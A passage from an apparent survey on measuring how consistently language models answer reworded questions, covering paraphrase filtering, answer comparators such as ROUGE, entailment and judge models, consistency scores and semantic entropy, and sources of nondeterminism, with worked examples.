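Mistakes in rewording medical questions can be especially subtle. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, used a model to reword 200 questions and told it not to change details such as negation, timing, severity or doses. They kept 1,776 of the 2,000 rewordings after requiring at least two of three entailment classifiers to find entailment in both directions, at a threshold of 0.85. Two judge models then rejected 23 of these. A clinician restored 8 and confirmed that the other 15 had changed the meaning, leaving 1,761. Fifteen errors in 1,776 is a low rate, but it depends on one clinician's opinion. The clinician did not review the 224 rewordings that the classifiers had rejected, so some of those may have kept the original meaning.

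Models' answers can also help find faulty rewordings. *FormInv* flagged rewordings on which most models failed, which found the errors in MathCheck for less than $10. But a shared failure doesn't prove that the wording is at fault. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on groups of four simple, closely related questions. In one group, 15 models failed the same question, even though reviewers had manually checked that it was clear and that its reference answer was correct. It is safer to have someone reread a flagged question than to delete it automatically, because automatic deletion would remove some of the model failures that the test is meant to find.

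### Choosing questions that already cause trouble

Some researchers keep only the questions that a model has answered inconsistently. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B three wordings of each multiple-choice question: the original, one written by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answered each wording with the options in eight different orders, and a wording passed only if all eight answers were right. Choi kept a question if one or two of its three wordings passed, so a single wrong answer out of 24 could qualify a question. About a third of the questions qualified (10,274 of 31,610).

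This selection makes the test more demanding, but the amount of inconsistency in *RoParQ* can't be taken as typical of ordinary questions. It also puts the model used for selection at a disadvantage. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest consistency score of the ten models on both general knowledge and mathematics. It scored below even Mistral-7B, which got only 34% of the mathematics answers right, compared with Llama's 74%. Selection probably explains part of this, although a model can also look consistent if it gets every wording of a question wrong.

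Kelly and colleagues also selected for failure, keeping a question only if at least one model on a panel got it wrong at least once. They avoided Choi's problem by scoring 18 models that were not on the panel. But flawed questions also make models fail, so selecting for failure tends to collect them. Kelly and colleagues removed the groups that people found difficult, then discarded 115 of the remaining 251 for problems such as ambiguity, wrong reference answers and unfaithful variants. The variants in a group can have different right answers, so the benchmark measures reliability on similar tasks and not strictly agreement across rewordings.

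Researchers can choose wordings to cause failures. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a model that rewords questions to expose factual inconsistency, and the reworded questions tend to be longer than the originals. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary rewording would change the answer.

### How many wordings, and whose

There is no standard number of wordings. Choi used three, while Alkaeed and colleagues generated ten rewordings per question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models kept producing new answers as the number of rewordings rose from zero to five, so stopping at one or two would have missed some of the inconsistency.

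The number of wordings also affects any score that requires every answer to agree. If a model has a 95% chance of giving its usual answer under each wording, independently of the others, it will give that answer under all three wordings 86% of the time, but under all ten only 60% of the time. Such scores are comparable only if the tests use the same number of wordings. When the total number of prompts is limited, a few wordings of many questions will usually give a better estimate of a model's average consistency, while many wordings of one question will better show whether its answer to that question is stable.

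Generating more rewordings of a question doesn't make them more like the questions people ask. *Say It Another Way* (2025) argues that common methods of generating rewordings ignore how users phrase and format their prompts, and so may underrepresent some groups of users. Privacy restricts access to real conversations, so the paper proposes rewording questions by explicit linguistic rules that approximate how users' prompts vary.

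Faghih and colleagues call their measurements conservative lower bounds, because real users' wording varies more than their filters allow. This is plausible, but any faulty rewordings that passed the filters would have raised the measurements. Real users also misspell words and leave out context, and many of their questions would fail a strict test of equivalence. Stricter filters give a tester more confidence that a changed answer is the model's fault, but they make the questions less like those that users type. Which model scores best can also depend on the kinds of rewording in the set, since *FormInv* found that no model was best on every kind.

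## Judging whether two answers mean the same

Once a model has answered every wording of a question, the researcher has to decide which answers agree. The tools for this range from a check for identical text to a second language model, and the choice of tool can greatly change the consistency score. The table compares the main tools on five pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair respond to the same question. Exact match and word overlap can be calculated by hand, while the other columns show what each kind of tool should give if it works as designed.

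| Answers | Exact match | Word overlap | Embeddings | Two-way entailment | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug is safe in pregnancy" / "The drug is not safe in pregnancy" | Different | 0.92 | Close | Contradiction | Different |
| "Paris" / "The capital of France is Paris" | Different | 0.29 | Close | Same, given the question | Same |
| "The bridge opened in 1943" / "The bridge opened in the 1940s" | Different | 0.73 | Close | One direction only | Depends on the instructions |
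| "The bridge opened in 1943" / "The bridge opened in 1947" | Different | 0.80 | Close | Contradiction | Different |
| "FBI" / "Federal Bureau of Investigation" | Different | 0 | Close | Same | Same |

### Matching words

Exact match accepts two answers only if their text is identical, usually after differences in capitalization and punctuation are removed. It takes almost no compute and suits answers with a fixed form, such as option letters, whole numbers and the single words in ParaRel. In free text, it misses most pairs of answers that mean the same, so a model can look inconsistent just because it words its answers differently. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of the FBI, whose name has several valid forms, and warns that hand-written matching rules produce both false matches and missed matches. For instance, a rule that searches for "safe in pregnancy"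 would also accept "not safe in pregnancy".

For short answers, exact match can still be good enough. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used agreement between answers to predict which ones were wrong, including on two sets of short factual questions. Replacing exact match with an entailment classifier made the predictions on those two sets slightly worse. In a check of 200 pairs of answers that the classifier had merged as having the same meaning, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

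Word overlap gives partial credit. The best-known measures belong to the ROUGE family, which researchers first used to grade summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. A common way to turn either count into a score is:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the first text} + \text{words in the second text}}$$

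The two drug answers have six and seven words and share six, so they score 12/13, or 0.92. "Paris" and the full sentence containing it score 0.29, so no threshold can accept the Paris pair and reject the drug pair. The two contradictory years also score higher than the year and its decade. Overlap takes little compute and works well for finding near-copies, as in the first filter of Faghih and colleagues, but it is a poor test of whether two answers mean the same.

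### Comparing embeddings

An embedding-based comparator measures how closely the embeddings of two answers point in the same direction. BERTScore, a popular variant, computes an embedding for each token in its context, matches each token with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. Both methods can detect that "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are related, but they tend to miss a negation or a changed digit.

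*Pass or Fail?* (2026), which tests models on Greek examinations, shows that BERTScore can give similar scores to answers of very different quality. It gave 0.70 to a completely wrong mathematics answer that a judge model scored at 0. It also rated one model at 66% on one exam and another model at 69% on a second exam, while the judge model gave them 31% and 83%. The judge model also made errors, sometimes giving a wrong answer a quarter of the marks for effort.

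The main advantage of embeddings is that they require less computation. *HEDGE* (2025) points out that the embedding model processes each answer once, while an entailment classifier has to process pairs. For 10 answers, comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 runs of the classifier, compared with 10 runs of the embedding model. For 100 answers, it takes 9,900 runs compared with 100. This makes embeddings useful for sorting large numbers of answers by topic before comparing them with a more precise method.

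### Entailment in both directions

An entailment classifier takes two texts in a fixed order and computes a probability for each of its three labels. Researchers either use the most probable label or set a probability threshold. Unlike the tools that need less computation, a good classifier labels the two drug answers as a contradiction even though they share words.

The order of the texts matters because 1943 and 1947 each entail "the 1940s", but "the 1940s" entails neither year. If entailment in one direction were enough to group two answers, 1943 and 1947 could end up in the same group through "the 1940s", even though they contradict each other. A model that gave all three answers would then look perfectly consistent. Requiring entailment in both directions prevents this.

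*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the two-way check to sort a model's sampled answers into groups. The program compares each answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions, and adds it to a group if both checks find entailment. An answer that matches no group starts a new one. Comparing with only one member saves a lot of computing, but because the classifier makes mistakes, the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

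*VISTA* (2026) avoids the problem of order by comparing all pairs and putting every chain of linked answers into one group, but a single wrong link can then merge two groups. It also has a judge model do the entailment checks and instructs it to ignore differences in level of detail. That instruction makes sense for "Paris" and "Paris, which lies on the Seine". But if the judge model also matched "the 1940s" with both "1943" and "1947", the chain would put the two years in one group, which the two-way check was supposed to prevent.

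Farquhar and colleagues attach the question to both answers before comparing them, because a short answer like "Paris" entails nothing on its own. This still leaves open how much detail two answers must share to count as the same. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it gave the date 1 October 1998 twice and only the year once. The program put the year in a separate group and wrongly treated the model as uncertain, although the year alone would probably have satisfied most people.

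People who check these groups mostly agree with them. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, an annotator sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers by meaning for 131 questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". On questions where the answers had more than one meaning, an entailment classifier matched the annotator on 85% of pairs and a judge model matched on 84%. Embedding methods matched on 66% to 82%, depending on their settings. A well-tuned embedding method can come close to the other two, but tuning it requires human labels.

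*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports another check, in which 94% of the grouping was correct. Most of the errors involved refusals and other empty answers that meant the same but used different words. A tester can avoid many of these errors by separating refusals from the other answers before grouping.

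Classifiers do worse outside the kind of text they learned from. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a classifier that inferred people's verdicts from their written reasons was right 81–88% of the time in six languages but only 56% of the time in Yoruba. In *LegalWiz* (2025), a classifier that searched for contradictions within legal documents found 81.6% of them, but only 37.3% of the passages it flagged were real contradictions. A judge model found 76.3% and was right about 74.4% of the passages it flagged. Annotators reviewed what the detectors had flagged, so these figures exclude any contradiction that every detector missed.

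### Judge models

A judge model can handle abbreviations, units and answers in different formats, so it is the most flexible way to compare free-text answers. It also usually takes the most computation per comparison, although a small judge may be enough. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared judge models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average, and the smaller model was more likely to reject an unusual rewording of a correct answer.

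In 2023, Raj and colleagues ran another comparison with volunteers' labels, using pairs of answers to 100 questions. The correlation with the labels was 0.26 for ROUGE-1, 0.55 for a paraphrase detector, 0.73 for an entailment classifier and 0.83 for a score based on how a language model grouped the answers. That last score also combines the answers differently, so its higher correlation doesn't show that the language model was better at comparing them.

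More recent checks are encouraging, at least for short answers that have a reference answer. In *SciEGQA* (2025), the majority verdict of five judge models matched people on 184 of 200 answers, with a kappa of 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Agreement was less exact when judging a model's answers against each other, which is closer to measuring consistency. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts and a judge model scored 100 lists of five answers according to how the answers grouped by meaning. The judge model gave the same score as the experts for 66% of the lists and came within one point for 91%. That is probably good enough for an average over many questions, but not for deciding whether a single response is inconsistent.

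Judge models can also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The method in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reduces this bias by scoring each pair twice, with the texts in different orders, and averaging the scores. If the two scores differ, the tester also learns that the pair is hard to judge.

### What the judge's instructions ask for

The tester can set how strict a judge model is through its instructions. The instructions in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), for example, allow rounding to one decimal place, so 6.69 matches 6.7. This rule suits many science problems but not questions that ask for an exact value.

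Unclear instructions can badly distort a judge model's verdicts. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared automatic verdicts with human labels on 900 answers from three small models. One set of instructions led judge models to reject any information missing from the short reference answer. Another told them to reject only contradictions and false claims. The study was about factual correctness, but the same problem arises when judging whether a short answer and a long one mean the same.

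People marked 147 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B as correct. GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of these under the first set of instructions and 40 under the second, and its kappa with the human labels rose from 0.02 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa changed much less, from 0.69 to 0.71, because it had already interpreted the first instructions more leniently. Two people labelling the same answers independently reached a kappa of 0.81. Both models were among the strongest when the study was done, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a more reliable judge.

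The entailment classifier had the same difficulty, and it had no instructions to correct for it. It checked whether the reference answer entailed the model's answer, and at the usual threshold it rejected 468 of the 499 correct answers across the three models. ROUGE-L mostly made the opposite error, accepting false answers that resembled the reference. Its best threshold was between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 used in earlier studies.

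Language models used as judges can give different verdicts when their instructions are reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested five judge models on 12 datasets, using the original instructions and four rewordings for each task. When the instructions were identical and the temperature was close to zero, repeated verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, but its results by task average 0.40. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are well below the kappa of 0.80 for ten people following the same reworded instructions.

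One of the tasks, rating how much information two texts had in common on a scale from 1 to 5, was close to comparing answers. Kappa on this task averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.23 for Qwen3-VL to 0.54 for GPT-4o. A yes-or-no question may be safer, since the original instructions produced the majority verdict in 94.7% of cases on yes-or-no tasks, compared with 44.0% on rating scales. However, kappa was also low on the yes-or-no tasks, which can happen when most verdicts are the same and chance agreement is high.

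Averages can hide this instability. On three datasets with human ratings, the best wording raised the correlation between the judges' scores and those ratings by at most 0.02 over the original. But when the judges graded four models on factual questions, the models' ranks changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings. GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and a Qwen model from first to fourth. On one set of dialogues, though, the ranking never changed.

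Combining several wordings helps, but how much depends on how cases without a majority verdict are handled. On the shared-information task, leaving those cases out raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.63, while keeping them and using their average score raised it to 0.61. On a set of dialogues, leaving them out raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.62, but keeping them raised it only to 0.51, so most of the gain there came from the exclusion. The paper didn't test whether asking five times with one wording at a higher temperature would have worked as well.

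### Comparing long answers

Long answers often agree on some points and conflict on others, so a single verdict on the whole text loses information. A better method is to split each answer into single claims and check each claim against the other answer. Valjakka and colleagues make a distinction, between a claim that a reference text fails to support and one that it contradicts, that also works for two model answers. For a claim $c$ in one answer and the full text $B$ of the other, there are three possibilities:

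$$\begin{aligned} B \models c &\quad \text{supported} \\ B \models \neg c &\quad \text{contradicted} \\ \text{neither} &\quad \text{omitted} \end{aligned}$$

One way to compare two answers is to split the first into claims and check whether the second supports, contradicts or omits each one. Suppose the first answer is "The drug is safe in pregnancy. It can cause nausea. Take it with food." and the second is "The drug is safe in pregnancy. Take it on an empty stomach." The second answer supports the claim about pregnancy, contradicts the one about food and omits the one about nausea. A tester who counted only supported claims would report one out of three, which treats the omission the same as the contradiction. Reporting the two separately is more informative, as is repeating the check in the other direction, since the second answer may contain claims that the first lacks.

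An omission can matter even when two answers don't conflict. For example, a patient could come to harm if only one answer warns about a dangerous interaction between two drugs. The tester may therefore want to list the claims that every answer should include.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. If a program reduces "The drug is safe in pregnancy, except in the first three months" to "The drug is safe in pregnancy", the claim will match an answer that leaves out the exception. Claims also need enough context to make sense alone, since "It can cause nausea" is useless without the drug's name.

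Farquhar and colleagues found another way to deal with omissions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. A language model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, and they sampled three new answers to each question and grouped these with the original claim. They used questions because a regenerated biography might describe someone's family where the original described their career. This method tests whether the model repeats a fact when asked for it directly, but a researcher who wants to know whether two finished texts agree still has to match their claims.

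### Checking the comparator

Novikova and colleagues found that most earlier studies of consistency relied on automatic measures alone, even though a comparator's mistakes affect the score. Researchers usually address this by having people label a sample of answer pairs from the same test and checking how often the comparator misjudges them.

It makes sense to check that a judge model is stable before comparing its judgments with people's. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) add typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to the instructions, and make the comparison only if the judge's behaviour stays nearly the same. They treat a full rewording of the instructions as a new measuring instrument that needs its own check. The results of *Prompt Lottery* support this and are also a good reason to publish the exact instructions.

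The human labels then give two rates. Let $q_1$ be the share of agreeing pairs that the comparator accepts, and $q_0$ the share of disagreeing pairs that it rejects. If the true share of agreeing pairs is $\theta$, the comparator will on average report:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for judgements of correctness, but it works equally well for agreement. With the paper's example values of $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a judge will report 84% agreement when 90% of a model's answer pairs really agree, and 60% when only 50% do. The judge therefore understates the consistency of the first model and overstates that of the second, which shrinks a real gap of 40 points to 24.

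Solving for $\theta$ gives a corrected score:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For a reported 84%, this gives 0.54/0.6 = 90%, the true score. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$. With 100 labelled pairs of each kind and a very large test, Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula puts the corrected score at 90% plus or minus about 9 points. They suggest labelling about ten examples of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind needs more labels.

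The rates can also differ from one tested model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Because the correction divides by this number, an error of one point in Gemma's raw score would become about 11 points in its corrected score. Fiedler also found a case where applying one model's rates to both made the more accurate model look clearly worse. The same could easily happen with consistency scores if one model writes brief answers and another adds details that the comparator misclassifies as disagreement. Labelling a separate sample for each model takes more work, but it shows whether a shared correction is safe.

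## Computing a consistency score

After comparing a model's answers, a researcher has to turn the comparisons into a number. Several formulas are common, and they can give quite different results for the same answers. Suppose a model answers five wordings of one question, and a comparator sorts the answers into two meanings, A (the correct one) and B.

| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
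| Answer | A | A | A | B | A |

### Scores for one question

Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that agree. Five answers form 10 pairs. The four A answers agree with each other in 6 of these, and the B answer disagrees with each A in the other 4, so pairwise agreement is 6/10, or 0.60. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, average this share over $M$ questions, where question $m$ has $K_m$ wordings:

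$$S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{agreeing pairs for question } m}{K_m(K_m-1)/2}$$

Another option is the share of wordings that get the commonest answer, which is 4/5, or 0.80. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, use this score, where $n_a$ is the number of wordings that got answer $a$:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\max_a n_a}{K}$$

Entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. If $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$, then:

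$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c = -(0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

Entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and higher entropy means less consistency. The next table shows the results of the three formulas for other sets of five answers.

| Answers | Pairwise agreement | Share of commonest answer | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
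| A A A B A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| A A A B B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| A A A B C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| A B C D E | 0 | 0.20 | 2.32 |

Pairwise agreement estimates how often two users who word a question differently will get the same answer. The share of the most common answer estimates how often one user will get the model's usual answer. It ignores how the remaining answers divide, so "A A A B B" and "A A A B C" both score 0.60. Entropy distinguishes them, but a figure in bits is harder to explain to someone who wants to know how often the model's answer will change.

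The scores also depend on the number of wordings. With five wordings, the share of the most common answer can't fall below 0.20, and entropy can't rise above 2.32 bits. Faghih and colleagues divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of rewordings to make scores more comparable across questions. In this example, dividing by the logarithm of five, the total number of wordings, gives 0.72/2.32, or 0.31. Pairwise agreement has the advantage that its expected value doesn't change when more wordings of the same kind are added.

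Pairwise agreement can itself be calculated in two ways. Faghih and colleagues also report the chance that two wordings drawn at random get different answers, calculated as $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$. This gives 0.32 for the worked example, although 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, because the formula allows the same wording to be drawn twice and a wording always agrees with itself. The two methods give nearly the same result with many wordings, but with five the difference is large enough to confuse a comparison between papers.

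None of these scores depends on whether A is correct. When Flouro and Chadwick asked a small model for the largest planet, its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and the most common answer had a share of only 0.20. A compressed version of the model scored 0.60 because it named the sun six times. To take correctness into account, a researcher can check whether the model was right on at least one wording (yes, in the worked example) and whether it was right on all of them (no).

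A mistake by the comparator can greatly change the scores. If the comparator wrongly put one of the four A answers in its own group, pairwise agreement would fall from 0.60 to 0.30 and entropy would rise from 0.72 to 1.37 bits.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to several answers that a model samples for one prompt. Farquhar and colleagues, who use it to detect likely errors, have two ways of deciding how much each group of answers counts. The probability-weighted form uses the probability that the model gave to each text:

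$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s} P(s \mid x)}, \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ is a sampled answer and $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning. $P(s \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the sum at the bottom covers all the sampled answers. The simple-count form replaces the first formula with the share of samples in each group:

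$$P(c \mid x) \approx \frac{\text{number of samples in } c}{\text{number of samples}}$$

Suppose the answers A, A, A, B, A were five samples for one prompt, each worded differently. Counting them gives an entropy of 0.72 bits, as before. But suppose the model gave the four A texts probabilities of 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the B text a probability of 0.20. The A texts also total 0.20, so each meaning has a weight of one half and the entropy is 1 bit, which means the model was more evenly divided than it appeared from the count.

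The weighted form gets more information out of a few samples, but it requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also gives short answers more weight, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, but the results are no longer true probabilities. The score also depends on the base of the logarithm, so 0.72 bits becomes 0.50 nats with natural logarithms, which are common in this literature.

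The simple count is the natural choice for comparing answers to different wordings of a prompt, because the probabilities of those answers are conditioned on different prompts and don't belong to a single distribution.

### Scores for a whole set of questions

Faghih and colleagues calculate several measures over a whole set of questions. Suppose the worked example is the first of four questions, and wording 1 is the original.

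| Question | 1 (original) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Second | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Third | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Fourth | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers wording $j$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\ell_i$ be the grade for the original wording and $m_i$ the majority grade. Over $N$ questions:

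$$\begin{aligned} \text{accuracy on any wording} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j r_{ij} \\ \text{accuracy on all wordings} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j r_{ij} \\ \text{mismatch rate} &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\ell_i \neq m_i] \\ \text{flip rate} &= P(\text{majority wrong} \mid \text{original right}) \end{aligned}$$

In the example, accuracy on any wording is 100% and accuracy on all wordings is 25%. The mismatch rate is 50%, because the original and majority answers differ on the second and third questions. The flip rate is 1/3, because the model got three questions right in their original wording and the majority answer was wrong on one of them. Faghih and colleagues also report the flip rate from wrong to right, which is 1/1.

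Accuracy is 75% both on the original wordings and by majority, because the third question's loss cancels the second question's gain. A researcher who compared only these figures would conclude that rewording had no effect. Similarly, Qwen-3 1.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 16.9% both ways, but its mismatch rate was 23%. Some of those mismatches may have been between a wrong answer and no answer, which Faghih and colleagues grade separately on that benchmark.

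The choice of grades also affects what counts as consistent. If the only grades are "correct" and "incorrect", a model that gives five different wrong answers is perfectly consistent. For the mathematics questions, Faghih and colleagues therefore calculated some of their scores a second time, counting each wrong number as a separate answer, to measure the stability of the answer itself rather than of its correctness.

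Faghih and colleagues estimate a model's knowledge by the share of questions it answers correctly in at least one wording, reasoning that a free-text answer, such as the name of a capital, is unlikely to be right by chance. This reasoning doesn't apply to questions with few possible answers. Random guessing on five wordings of a yes-or-no question would produce at least one correct answer 97% of the time.

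Accuracy on all wordings has the opposite problem, since one wrong answer fails the whole question. Humanity's First Exam applies a similarly strict standard to easy questions, and Rojas (2026) reports a top score of 92.4% on it in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

### Why an identical prompt gets different answers

In the worked example, the fourth wording may not have caused the answer B, because the model might have answered B to any of the five wordings on another run. The formulas so far don't separate the effect of wording from variation between runs.

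At temperatures above zero, random sampling is the obvious cause of variation between runs. A tester can make the sampling repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting value of the random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from numerical variation, which a fixed seed doesn't remove. Thinking Machines traced most of the numerical variation to batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't control, so the same request can produce different results even if the server always processes the same set of requests in the same way.

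Batch size affects the order of addition, which can change the result of even a short sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first step rounds away the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The rounding differences inside a language model are usually far smaller.

Hardware is another source of variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that accuracy varied between them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that, for calculations in a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, varied by up to 9 percentage points, or about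 three problems, and output length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the variation considerably.

Mixture-of-experts models have an additional source of variation. They pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. According to *DiFR* (2025), the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch.

Fixing the order of addition makes the output repeatable on one type of chip, but it slows the server down. In a test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. Someone who tests a model through a company's service usually can't control the chip or the software. It is therefore unsafe to assume, as Flouro and Chadwick do, that greedy decoding removes all the noise and that any remaining disagreement must come from the wording.

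Answers can also change from one day to the next, because companies update their models and many chatbots search the web. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks and found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases. Full Fact's definition of consistency includes both giving the same answer over time and giving the same answer to different wordings of a question. Failures of these two kinds have different causes and are best scored separately. Some changes over time are correct, for example when a government changes a policy.

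### Subtracting repeat agreement

A tester can send every prompt twice to separate the effect of wording from chance. Suppose that in the worked example the second run gives the same answers as the first, A for wordings 1, 2, 3 and 5 and B for wording 4. All five repeats agree, so repeat agreement is 1.00. The ten answers form 40 pairs in which the wordings differ, and 24 of these agree, so rewording agreement is still 0.60. The gap of 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40 suggests that the wording affects the answers.

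If wording 4 gets A the second time, repeat agreement is 4/5, or 0.80. Of the 40 pairs with different wordings, 32 now agree, which is also 0.80. The gap is zero, so these answers show no sign that the wording had an effect. One question is far too little evidence for either conclusion, but the gap can be averaged over hundreds of questions.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, apply this method to judge models. They ask judges to do four tasks: decide whether a statement is true, rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choose the more relevant of two passages, and choose the better of two responses. The 880 items come from collections that people had already labelled. Each item stays the same while the instruction changes, for example from "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?" The judge sees each instruction twice, and the score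 is:

$$\Delta = \text{rewording agreement} - \text{repeat agreement}$$

On summary coherence, claude-haiku gave the same rating under both wordings for 0.792 of the summaries, compared with 0.998 when the identical prompt was repeated. Nearly all of the −0.206 gap is due to the wording. deepseek-v4-flash had a smaller gap of −0.054, with agreement of 0.616 under rewording and 0.670 on repeats. This smaller gap does not show that deepseek-v4-flash is less sensitive to wording, because its ratings already varied so often on identical prompts that rewording could lower agreement only a little further.

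The mathematics shows how strong this effect can be. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that a judge gives label $k$ under the two wordings. If separate runs are independent, two runs of the first wording agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, two runs of the second agree with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$, and one run of each agree with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives the expected gap for one item:

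$$\Delta = \sum_k p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

A hypothetical judge with two labels always gives the same verdict on an identical prompt, but its verdict changes with the wording on 20% of items. Its repeat agreement is 1.00 and its rewording agreement is 0.80, a gap of −0.20. If noise makes the judge give its usual verdict for each wording only 80% of the time, repeat agreement falls to 0.68 and rewording agreement to 0.61, a gap of −0.07. These figures are close to those of deepseek-v4-flash, even though the hypothetical judge is as sensitive to wording as it was before the noise. The small gap for deepseek-v4-flash therefore doesn't rule out that it is as sensitive to wording as claude-haiku.

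Bellibatlu and colleagues saw the same thing when they ran claude-haiku inside an agent harness, which is software that manages a model's work on longer jobs. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and didn't let them set the temperature. Compared with direct access to the same model, repeat agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and the gap shrank from −0.206 to −0.124. Across the four tasks, the gap was 40% to 86% smaller.

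Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a gap when repeat agreement is below 0.90, which excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task that have a score. The rule is sensible, but it selects results using part of the quantity being measured, so they also report the averages without the rule. Another solution would be to send each wording many times and compare the majority answers. In the example with 80% reliability, the majority answer from nine runs would match the usual verdict about 98% of the time.

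### The JudgeSense results

Averaged over the judges, agreement fell on all four tasks after rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a gap smaller than 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. They don't rely on testing whether the gap differs from zero, because the formula makes the expected gap negative whenever the two wordings lead to even slightly different probabilities.

| Task | Average gap with the 0.90 floor | Average gap without it | Larger than 0.02? |
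|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary (1 to 5) | −0.181 | −0.158 | Yes |
| Truth of a statement (yes or no) | −0.057 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Better response (A or B) | −0.045 | −0.042 | Not established |
| More relevant passage (A or B) | −0.034 | −0.039 | Not established |

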